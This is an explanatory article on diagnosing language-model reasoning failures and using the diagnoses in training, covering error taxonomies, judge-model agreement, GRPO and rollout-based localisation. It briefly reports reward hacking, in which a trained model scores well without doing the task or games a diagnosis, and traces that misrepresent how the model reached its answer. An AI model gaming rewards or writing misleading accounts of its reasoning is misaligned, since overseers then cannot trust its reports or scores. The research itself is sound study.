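# Diagnosing how language models fail at reasoning, and using the diagnosis to train more reliable models

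## What diagnosing a reasoning failure means and how it could guide training

Large language models do better on hard questions when they write out their working before they answer, and developers now train them to do this at length. But a model may still miscount, or apply a rule where it does not hold, and then get the same question right a minute later. Diagnosing a reasoning failure means finding what caused a wrong answer and describing the cause generally enough that someone could recognise the same fault in a new case. Researchers hope to use such diagnoses to decide what to train a model on next. It is unclear whether this works better than the same amount of ordinary training, because ordinary training already works very well.

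The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness. It distinguishes poor performance on a task from performance that looks adequate but proves unstable when someone rewords the question or changes a detail. Much of the interest in diagnosis comes from this instability, which is easy to miss in a benchmark score.

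### Traces, steps and hidden states

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its reasoning trace is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Researchers divide the trace into steps, often a sentence or a line each.

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. It correctly counts 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. It then says that the numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 24, of which there are 4, and answers 25 + 16 − 4 = 37. The numbers divisible by both are actually the multiples of 12, of which there are 8, so the right answer is 33. The arithmetic in the model's last step is valid, but it uses the wrong count from the step before.

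Checking the answer shows only that 37 is wrong, but someone who reads the trace can see that the model multiplied 4 by 6 where it needed their least common multiple, 12. If the model does this regularly, it is a failure mode, meaning a recurring error that one could look for in other problems. If the next ten attempts all use 12, it was a slip, and there may be little to fix.

Researchers can look for reasoning failures in a model's hidden states as well as in its trace. A model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from which it computes the next layer's state and eventually the next token. Hidden states carry information that may never appear in the trace, but they are much harder to read, and a researcher has to train a separate tool to extract that information.

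### How training uses right and wrong answers

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one hidden state into the next. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example solutions and adjusts the weights to make each token of those solutions more probable. This method requires good example solutions, and it counts every token equally, whether the token expresses the key idea or is just a comma.

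Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only an answer that a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less so. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek applied this method to its base model without supervised fine-tuning first. Each training step sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions and gave rewards only for a correct answer and a required format. The model was never told what it had been doing wrong, but its single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Leading models have long since passed that score.

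The algorithm behind this result is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without one and compares the attempts at a problem with each other. If a group of n attempts earns rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

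and every token in the attempt gets that same number as its weight in the update. Say a model tries the divisibility problem 8 times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Other groups of 8 work out as follows.

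| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect on training. At the two ends of the table, where all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the problem. (The original method also penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. That penalty still applies, but it contains no information about the mathematics.) *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that problems a model has mastered and problems it always fails both waste training effort for this reason. The waste hardly matters for mastered problems, but for the others it means the model gets no training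 signal where it is weakest.

Sampling more attempts per group helps only to a limited extent when a model rarely solves a problem. If it succeeds once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success about 85% of the time. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, that rises to over 98%. Such failures need another approach, such as easier problems that build up to the hard one, a worked solution, or a hint partway through.

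GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but it still locates errors to some extent by comparing attempts that share some steps and differ in others. In the example above, the two correct counts at the start of a failed attempt get −0.58, just like the false claim about 24. But the advantages in a group sum to zero. If all eight attempts open with the same two correct counts, the two successes push those tokens up by 2 × 1.73, the six failures push them down by 6 × 0.58, and the pushes cancel if the attempts are of equal length. The false claim occurs only in failed attempts, so it gets a net push down. To improve on this, an explicit diagnosis has to locate errors using fewer attempts, or locate them when comparison cannot work because no attempt succeeded.

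### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. Reliability is how consistently it is right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Suppose a model is 97% accurate. If it has an independent 3% chance of failing on each try at any question, its chance of answering a question correctly eight times in a row is 0.97⁸, or about 78%. If it instead always fails on the same 3% of questions and never on the others, it gets all eight tries right on 97% of questions. Both cases produce the same single-try score, but they need different fixes.

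Benchmarks that sample each task repeatedly can show whether a model is unable to solve a task or solves it unreliably. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports both for 507 business tasks that models carried out as agents, with 20 tries per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a single-try accuracy of 58.3% and an estimated pass^20 of 46.9%. If every try at every task had the same independent chance of success, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be about one in 50,000, so Astra's failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of only 17.6%, so it was unreliable on most of the tasks it could solve.

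The most direct measurement for leading models comes from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries, all five could solve every family. When a model had to answer every variant correctly on every try, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, this strict score was between 7.6 and 80.1 percentage points lower than the four-try score.

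*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly on all four tries, for sixteen correct answers in total. Faisal reports that the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on whole families. If its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen answers right only 70% of the time. So the errors here are also concentrated in a small number of families, where the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

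The exam's scores probably understate how well models do on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, according to Faisal. The errors are also weighted toward visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers, partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Extra reasoning before the answer helped much less on visual questions than on text. Visual errors are hard to diagnose from the trace alone, because a model that miscounts the mugs in a picture can write "there are five mugs" and reason correctly from there.

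Stronger models also tend to be more reliable. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports three runs each of two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on tracing a system fault to its source. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved on some runs and missed on others was 7–8% for Sol, compared with 32–36% for Luna. Strong models can still be inconsistent. On 17 engineering simulation tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 77.1% chance of succeeding all three times.

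### Where the idea comes from

Marking where reasoning goes wrong predates current reasoning models. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the individual steps of a model's mathematical solutions, then used the labels to train a reward model, a network that scores another model's output. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek then tried step scores within GRPO. A reward model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. A false claim late in a trace still lowers the advantage of the sound steps before it, but no longer lowers the advantage of sound steps after it.

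By 2025 DeepSeek had dropped the approach for reasoning tasks. It explains in *DeepSeek-R1* that learned reward models, whether they score steps or whole answers, are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model also took a lot of computing and complicated the process. Reward hacking is also a risk for any scheme in which one model diagnoses another during training, because the model being trained can learn to game the diagnosis.

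Most later work diagnoses failures outside the reward. Some researchers sort errors into taxonomies. Others, such as Liang and colleagues, choose new problems for a model based on the ones it fails. Still others look for signs of failure in repeated attempts and in hidden states.

### What has to be true for a diagnosis to help

A diagnosis can make a model more reliable only if five conditions hold, and a study can easily establish one or two of them without establishing the rest.

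The categories have to be reproducible. One person might label the claim about 24 a conceptual error, another a calculation error and a third missing knowledge. Judge models, the language models that researchers use to label or grade other models' output at scale, can disagree in the same way. If the label depends on who assigns it, a training set built from "conceptual errors" is partly a random sample of errors. Even agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, since two judge models with similar training may make the same mistake.

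Diagnosing a failure requires locating the step that caused it. In the example, the wrong number 37 appears in the last line, but the error is one line earlier. Errors are harder to locate in longer traces because reasoning models often revise their earlier steps. DeepSeek saw the word "wait" become much more frequent in its model's traces during training. A false step that the model later corrects did not cause the wrong answer. Some failures have no single location, for instance when the model starts with an approach that cannot work.

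A diagnosis has to name the real cause of the failure. One test is to replace "24" with "12" and let the model continue. If it still gets the answer wrong, the diagnosis was at best incomplete. If it reaches 33, the step mattered, but the test does not show why the model wrote "24", and the correction also made the problem easier. A better test is to vary the question. A model that multiplies instead of taking the least common multiple should fail with 6 and 10 but succeed with 4 and 9, because the product of 4 and 9 is also their least common multiple.

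Targeted training uses a diagnosis to choose the data, the reward or which weights to update. To show that the diagnosis helped, it has to beat a matched control with the same budget and equally difficult problems but no diagnosis. Improvement alone is weak evidence, since undirected training took a model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME. Difficulty has to match because GRPO gets its strongest signal from problems the model solves about half the time, so a targeted problem set near that level may win for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. The main baseline of Liang and colleagues trains for the same number of steps on the original problems, which controls for the length of training but not for the supply of new problems at a suitable difficulty. A strict comparison would also count the compute spent on the diagnosis, which could have been used for more attempts.

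Finally, the training has to improve reliability, and accuracy can rise without much improvement in it. If a model always solves half its questions and solves each of the others on 50% of tries, its accuracy is 75%, and its chance of solving a question eight times in a row, averaged over questions, is 50.2%. Training that raises the success rate on every shaky question from 50% to 60% brings accuracy to 80%, but the eight-in-a-row rate only to 50.8%. Training that completely fixes a fifth of the shaky questions and leaves the rest unchanged also brings accuracy to 80%, but it raises the eight-in-a-row rate to 60.2%. A well-aimed diagnosis should produce the second pattern, which only repeated tries will reveal. Repeated runs also help separate real gains from noise. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, three identical runs of one agent on the weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76%, a spread larger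 than many of the improvements that training papers report.

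## Classifying errors from the written reasoning

The most common way to diagnose reasoning failures is to read a model's reasoning traces and sort the errors into types. Researchers give the model problems with known answers and keep the traces that end in a wrong answer. They choose the categories either by reading the traces or by having another model group them. People or a judge model then put each trace into a category, and the researchers report each category's share of the failures, for example 23% for calculation errors.

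The method works on any model that shows its reasoning, and a developer can use the result as a list of things to train. But the share of errors in each category is only as accurate as the labels, and several studies from 2026 suggest that the labels depend heavily on how the labelling instructions are worded.

### Where the categories come from

In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, built their error categories by hand. They ran Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a benchmark of school and early university mathematics. They analysed 583 wrong answers, starting from the coarse categories of earlier work and splitting them wherever they saw a group of similar errors.

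The errors fell into 21 classes. The largest was applying a theorem where its conditions do not hold, with 77 cases. Misread figures and tables came next with 69, followed by wrong arithmetic (61), invalid inferences (57) and ignored conditions (53). The model misremembered a theorem or formula in only 19 cases. In 37 cases it reached the right result but gave a different final answer, and in 15 the model was right and the benchmark's answer or the marking was wrong. The false claim about 24 in the divisibility example probably belongs to the largest class, because multiplying two numbers to find their common multiples works only if they share no factor greater than 1.

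Reading hundreds of traces is slow, so others have automated the procedure. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a judge model receives the question, any reference answer and some correct attempts by other models. The judge lists what a correct answer requires, checks the failed attempt against that list and writes a short label for the first major error. A model then merges these labels into categories, batch by batch, and assigns every error to one of them. The pipeline produced 17 categories from about 7,000 failures, sampled from 83 models on 35 datasets. The second most common error was leaving out something the question had asked for, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say researchers have largely overlooked.

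Error categories derived from a model's critiques may partly reflect that model's habits. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, derives eight error categories from critiques written by Qwen3.5-27B, then has Gemma-4-31B critique the same steps. Most categories' shares changed by only a few percentage points, but "reversed reasoning" made up 25.7% of inference errors in Qwen's critiques and 13.3% in Gemma's.

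Another approach is to cluster all the reasoning, including the parts that went well. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* clusters every sentence that two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, wrote on school word problems. Both were almost perfect at sequential calculation and much worse at counting combinations under restrictions. An ordinary error taxonomy cannot show this difference because it only contains failures. If 20% of a model's errors are counting errors, the model may be bad at counting, or it may just have had a lot of counting to do.

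The survey by Song and colleagues classifies published findings, rather than individual traces, by the kind of reasoning and the kind of failure. The reasoning can be embodied (about the physical world), informal (everyday and social judgement) or formal (logic, mathematics and code). Fundamental failures come from how models are built and affect many tasks, application-specific limitations show up in one domain, and robustness issues are inconsistencies under small changes. The survey often places a failure under two of these kinds of failure. For example, it treats cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to the order of information, as fundamental failures that also appear as robustness issues. This scheme is fine for organising a literature, but nobody could use it to label a single trace. The claim about 24 is clearly a failure of formal reasoning, but finding out whether it is also a robustness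 issue would take repeated attempts and reworded questions.

### A prompt built from error classes

Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether their error classes could help improve a model. They turned eight of the more frequent classes into five questions added to the prompt, such as whether the model has extracted all the conditions in the text and whether it has verified the prerequisites of each theorem. They compared this prompt with the ordinary one, with a prompt that only added a request to pay attention, and with a prompt that added two general questions about logic and understanding the problem. The table gives the average number of wrong answers on 4,300 MATH problems over ten runs.

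| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,110.9 | 691.7 | 2,058.1 |
| Request to pay attention | 1,104.8 | 596.2 | 2,067.7 |
| Two general questions | 1,102.0 | 473.8 | 2,067.0 |
| Five questions from eight classes | 1,078.5 | 442.5 | 2,021.6 |

The detailed prompt did best on all three models, by statistically significant but small margins. It raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points compared with the two general questions. On Qwen3-32B, the detailed prompt removed 249 errors, but the general questions, which can be written without studying 583 traces, also removed 218 of those.

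The comparison is roughly a matched control, but the detailed prompt is longer, and Yoshida and colleagues chose its wording by trying it with Llama on 700 separate problems. Five equally specific questions about rare errors would have made a better control. Many of the 4,300 problems also supplied the errors used to define the classes. Nobody labelled the errors that remained, so it is unknown whether errors in the eight targeted classes became less common or the prompt just made the models more careful in general.

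### Sign errors and matrix size

Categories are easier to apply when the task is narrow. In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq (2026) gave ten models 660 linear algebra problems on 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 matrices, without tools. They classified the 1,156 failures by the first step that departs from the correct calculation, using ten main tags and a few that apply only to eigenvalue problems. Some of the rules leave little to judgement. If a wrong value has the right magnitude, the tag is "sign error", and if the magnitude is wrong too, it is "arithmetic".

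A Gemini model assigned the tags, a second call to the same model checked each one, and people reviewed recurring disagreements. The final tags matched the researchers' own labels on 92.6% of 593 responses. Agreement was 100% for 3×3 matrices and 89.7% for 5×5.

| Matrix size | Failures in 2,200 attempts | Sign errors | Calculation abandoned or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 100 | 33 (33.0%) | 17 (17.0%) |
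| 4×4 | 394 | 123 (31.2%) | 107 (27.2%) |
| 5×5 | 662 | 114 (17.2%) | 312 (47.1%) |

Most of the sign errors on the larger matrices come from determinants. A common method, cofactor expansion, breaks a determinant into smaller ones and adds them with alternating signs. A 3×3 matrix has 3 of these smaller determinants, a 4×4 matrix has 12 and a 5×5 matrix has 60, so larger matrices have more signs to track. The number of sign errors nearly quadruples from 3×3 to 4×4, then levels off because many models stop calculating and make up a result.

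Sign errors' share of failures almost halves between 4×4 and 5×5, although their number hardly changes. The shares alone might suggest that the models had become better at signs. The rate of sign errors per attempt (5.6% at 4×4 and 5.2% at 5×5) is more useful for choosing training data, because it limits how many answers a perfect fix could correct.

Only Gemini-3.0-Pro made no sign errors at any size. OpenAI's o1 made 2, GPT-5.2 made 3 and Qwen3-235B made 4, while GPT-4o made 78 and Qwen2.5-72B made 93. These models are now some way behind the best. Gemini's result needs some caution because Gemini also tagged the errors. This matters only for the eigenvalue problems, where all 45 of its failures occurred, since it solved every determinant. The tags identify sign errors, but not what inside the model caused them.

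Agarwal and colleagues also ran a test that would be useful for more taxonomies. They had noticed that models which relied on cofactor expansion usually failed on 5×5 determinants, while several of the best models used Gaussian elimination, which takes far fewer operations. To check whether the choice of method caused the failures, they told five of the cofactor models to use Gaussian elimination instead. This barely helped. The weakest models stayed at or near zero, Claude-4.5-Sonnet solved 5.3% of the problems it had failed before, and Mistral-Large solved 26.9%. The models now went wrong as soon as the elimination produced fractions. The choice of method had predicted failure very well but was not the main cause.

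### When one trace fits two categories

Most reasoning errors have no rule as clear as the one for signs. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure a failure called Compositional Collapse, in which a model notices a required part of a problem and then drops or misapplies it. There were three other categories: Reasoning Drift, where the early steps are correct but a later error spoils the rest; Format Instability, where the output breaks a required format; and a category for everything else.

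One problem from Yoshida and colleagues shows how Collapse and Drift can overlap. A friend has at least 200 eggs, and packing them in either twelves or thirteens leaves one over. The task is to find the smallest possible number of eggs. Llama reasoned that the number minus one must be a multiple of both 12 and 13, and so of 156, and answered 157. But 157 is less than 200, so the right answer is 313.

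Suppose the model had begun its trace by noting that there are at least 200 eggs and had then continued as it did. The error would count as Collapse, because the model noticed a condition and then dropped it. It would also count as Drift, because the early steps were correct and a later one went wrong. Collapse suggests training on problems with many conditions to track, while Drift suggests practice at checking late steps.

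In Beesetty's data, twelve models, from the small Neural-Chat-7b with 0.5% accuracy to Claude Haiku 4.5 with 70.2%, attempted 22 school-level word problems built on eight templates. The problem set covered 11 languages, but each problem appeared in only nine. After 60 records were removed because the pipeline had broken down, 2,316 remained, of which 1,546 were failures. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of each error category separately. It found evidence of more than one category in 775 failures (50.1%), and in 761 of those the pair was Collapse and Drift.

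To give each failure a single label, Beesetty's program tested the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. Collapse was the most common failure in all 12 models when the program tested for it first, but Drift was the most common in 11 of them when Drift was tested first. Across the six orders that can give different results, the share of failures labeled Collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. The range is this wide because about a quarter of failures showed evidence of Collapse alone and another half showed it together with something else, so the label for that half depended on the order.

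The overlap was worst in the weakest models, but it still affected 38.7% of failures among the eight models with at least 10% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge, was the only model whose leading category stayed the same after the swap. Its errors may have been easier to tell apart, or it may have been more decisive about its own work, but the data are not enough to tell which.

### How well raters agree

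Reporting every label that applies would solve the problem of order, provided the labels are right. One way to check them is to have someone else label the same traces. Raw agreement can be misleading here, because two people who both answer "no" nearly all the time will usually agree whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out labels at random at their own usual rate, then

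κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Beesetty had native speakers of all 11 languages judge 179 traces. The speakers answered up to two questions about each trace. The first was whether the model got the problem right. The second, asked only about wrong answers, was whether the model had picked up on an important detail but later lost track of it or used it badly. For the 142 traces with answers they judged wrong, their responses to the second question compare with the judge model's labels as follows.

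| | Speaker: Collapse | Speaker: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge model: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

The judge model and the speakers agreed on 72 of the 142 cases, so pₒ is 0.507. The judge model labeled 66.2% of cases "Collapse" and the speakers 36.6%. By chance, both would use the label in 0.662 × 0.366 = 24.2% of cases and neither would in 0.338 × 0.634 = 21.4%, so pₑ is 0.457. Kappa is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09. The same raters had a kappa of 0.932 on whether the answer was correct.

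A kappa this low could mean that Collapse is too vague for anyone to apply, or that the judge model applied it badly. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the 142 traces again.

| Question | Raters | Traces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer? | Judge model and first speakers | 178 | 0.932 |
| Collapse? | Judge model and first speakers | 142 | 0.093 |
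| Collapse? | First and second speakers | 121 | 0.659 |
| Collapse? | Judge model and second speakers | 106 | 0.147 |
| Collapse? | Judge model with the speakers' instructions, and second speakers | 106 | 0.636 |

The last three rows leave out the 21 traces that the second speakers marked "unclear", and the last two also leave out another 15 that the judge model marked "unclear" under the speakers' instructions. (The first speakers could answer "not sure", but none did.) People could apply the category fairly consistently, and so could the same judge model once it had their instructions. The judge's original instructions differed in four ways: they extended the category to details the model had invented, asked for evidence of every failure type at once, gave no example, and told the judge to mark against the reference answer. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered.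 All the speakers saw the same example, which may have led them to read the category in the same narrow way.

A second judge model would not have exposed the problem, because judges given the same prompt can share its faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original instructions, agreed considerably more with the original judge (0.348) than with either group of speakers (at most 0.090).

For targeted training, labelling errors on individual traces matter more than the overall shares, because the labels determine which traces go into the training set. Two raters can report similar shares while disagreeing about how to label individual traces. In this sample, the judge model labelled 94 traces as Collapse, and the first speakers agreed on 38. By their judgment, about 60% of a training set built from those labels would be something other than Collapse.

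Other studies suggest that the difficulty depends on what the judge has to decide. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.94 between a judge model and each of two people on whether a trace mainly tries to solve a problem or concludes that it is unsolvable. *BiasTrace* (2026), which labels behaviours in traces that lead to biased outputs, reports a kappa of 0.64 to 0.84 for some labels and 0.30 to 0.46 for others. It dropped two more labels, "missing logic" and "unresolved", because their kappa fell below 0.3. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports 88.0% agreement between a judge and two people over 17 error codes, but a kappa of only 0.538. Together, these two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement.

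*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) gives the starkest example. It examines how compression changes the reasoning of five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two people applied the six categories to 300 outputs with a kappa of 0.906, and they agreed perfectly on "confidence snowballing", where one early error carries through otherwise correct reasoning. Two judge passes over 600 outputs agreed on 71.3% overall but on 0% of the snowballing cases. Yet the study uses a judge model's labels for one of its main findings, that snowballing almost disappears when the smallest model is compressed. Oladri and colleagues mark the category as lower-confidence, but the apparent drop could easily come from the judge's labelling rather than from a change in the model's reasoning.

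### A translation error that looked like a reasoning failure

Beesetty's judge model marked Collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did. Most of the excess came from two problems, where the ratio was 4.18. The ratio was only 1.17 across the other problems, so the overall figure doesn't show that judge models generally exaggerate this failure.

Both problems involve counting spotted puppies. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", so all 702 of his puppies count as spotted and the answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots". A model that reads them correctly should answer 99 out of 900, or 11%, which is the answer in the Bengali traces. All 12 models scored zero on these problems in both languages.

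The judge model was given the translated question and the reference answer of 89%, and judged that the models had lost track of the spots. It labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese traces as Collapse, while the two groups of speakers gave that label to 4 and 8. One speaker pointed out, without being asked, that the translated question never said the puppies had spots. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had missed this omission because all the numbers were still there.

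Training on these labels would do harm. For example, reinforcement learning on the Bengali problem would reward the model for answering 89%, which does not follow from the question it was given.

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

- Change the order in which the program tests the categories, and see whether the leading one changes.
- Report how many failures carry more than one label.
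- Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. An interim sample of six languages had shown almost no gap between the judge model (62.1% Collapse) and the speakers (58.6%), because the first languages to come back were the ones the models handled best.
- If the judge model and the people differ in one direction, find the items responsible before reporting the difference as a rate.

The checks take little effort, and there seems to be no good reason to skip them. Beesetty's evidence covers only school-level word problems and one category that Beesetty defined, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

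### What a wrong label costs

Fixed rules can label errors without a judge model. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) studied LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on the school math word problems of the GSM8K benchmark, where its accuracy was 27.8%. A program extracted the equations from each trace, checked them with computer algebra and applied a series of rules to sort the failures into eight types.

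The main limit of such rules is that most of the wrong traces, 67.1%, contained no wrong equation. In one question, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but the plan makes no sense, and the right answer is $18.

The rules label the training problems, which have reference answers. For new problems, Hegde trained a classifier to predict the same types from the trace. Its recall, the share of each type that it recognises, was 98.9% for traces that were cut off and 95.3% for traces that never engage with the question. Recall was much lower for the types that matter most: 69.2% for wrong plans, 42.5% for calculation errors and 38.2% for misread questions. The classifier misdiagnosed more than half of the calculation errors and more than half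 of the misread questions, which are two of the three largest types.

Hegde then used the diagnosis to guide a second attempt, showing the model worked examples suited to the type of failure. On 1,068 failures labeled by the rules, this retry solved 18.5%, compared with 15.1% for a retry that ignored the type. The gain from diagnosis is small but statistically significant (p = 0.010).

With predicted labels, most of the benefit disappeared. On the test set, the classifier's label was correct 59% of the time. The system flagged 540 answers for a retry, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were right. Retries corrected 58 of the wrong answers and made 50 of the right ones wrong, a net gain of 8 questions out of 1,319, which is indistinguishable from noise.

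The repair rate was 12.3%, compared with 16.1% in the training run, and Hegde attributes the drop to mislabelling. At the higher rate, the same retries would have fixed about 76 answers, for a net gain of 26. By this rough estimate, wrong labels removed two thirds of the benefit. These figures come from retries, but training data chosen using the same labels would have the same problem, and nobody would see which examples were mismatched.

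### When the trace does not show the computation

Even a perfectly reliable label describes only what the model wrote. Models can write plausible steps that had little to do with how they reached the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a trace that supports one option while an estimate of the model's internal commitment points to another. If the labelled step did not produce the answer, training the model to write a better step may improve the explanation without fixing the error.

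Hegde's study partly tests whether a model follows the plan it wrote down. A program changes one number in the question, works out what the calculation in the trace would now give, and puts the changed question to the model. In the egg-selling example, raising the price from $2 to $5 should have changed the model's answer from 82 to 205 if it was following its written plan, but it answered 450.

Across 847 traces, the prediction matched the model's new answer for 54.5% of the correct traces but only 16.4% of the wrong ones. Some of the mismatches must come from inconsistency, since the model got only 28.6% of the changed questions right. But for this model at least, the written steps were a less reliable guide to its behaviour in the wrong traces, which are the ones that most need a diagnosis.

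## Classifying failures by whether another attempt would succeed

Researchers can also diagnose a failed trace without anyone reading it. They cut the trace off partway and have the model continue from there many times. If the model often reaches the right answer from the end of step 5 but never from the end of step 6, then step 6 probably caused the failure, even if a judge model would blame a different step. The method needs no error categories, only a program that can check final answers. But it takes a lot of compute, and the labels are noisy at the number of attempts researchers can practically run.

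### Estimating the chance of recovery

A rollout is one sampled continuation of a problem or a partial trace, run to a final answer. The continuation value of a partial trace is the probability that a rollout from it ends in a correct answer. Researchers estimate it with the rollout rate, the share of K rollouts from the same point that succeed. If 6 of 8 rollouts succeed, the estimate is 0.75.

Sampling rollouts from several points along a trace shows how the success rate changes as the trace proceeds. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) samples 16 rollouts from each of ten equally spaced points in failed traces by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the 2026 AIME. In the traces it shows, the success rate starts high, drops sharply and stays low. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) samples 64 rollouts at each position to look for drops between one token and the next, and finds that deleting the token at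 the drop can restore performance.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, use these curves to classify failures. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, with four attempts at nearly all of them. Each model produced 144,000 traces, and 20% of the 4B model's traces and 17% of the 8B model's were wrong. Each step is at least 400 tokens long, so it may contain several lines of working like those in the divisibility example.

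### Three types of failure

Let Vₜ be the continuation value after step t, where step 0 is the bare problem. The best reachable value at step t is the highest continuation value at that step or any later step of the same trace:

V*ₜ = max of Vₛ over all s ≥ t

The failure step is the first step at which V*ₜ is at or below 0.1. Because V*ₜ looks ahead to the end of the trace, it can never rise again once it has fallen. A wrong trace then belongs to one of three types:

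- A capability gap has its failure step at 0. The model almost never reached the answer, even starting from the bare problem.
- A mid-trace failure (a "PIT" in the paper) has its failure step at 1 or later. The trace was recoverable at first and then stopped being so.
- A near miss has no failure step. A correct answer stayed within reach to the end, and the model still gave a wrong one.

The table works through four invented traces, with 8 rollouts at each step.

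| Rollout rates at steps 0 to 4 | Best reachable values | Failure step | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.625, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.625, 0.5, 0, 0 | 3 | Mid-trace failure |
| 0.75, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 3 | Mid-trace failure |
| 0.75, 0.625, 0.5, 0, 0.125 | 0.75, 0.625, 0.5, 0.125, 0.125 | None | Near miss |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Capability gap |

In the first trace, half the rollouts succeed after step 2 and none do after step 3, so step 3 is the failure step. In the second, every rollout fails after step 1, but half succeed after step 2. The model may have noticed its mistake, or the eight failures may have been bad luck. Either way, the model could still reach the correct answer after step 1. A rule from earlier work, which picks the first step with the lowest success rate, would have chosen step 1. On real mid-trace failures, that rule and this one chose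 the same step only 15.4% of the time for the 4B model and 12.5% for the 8B model.

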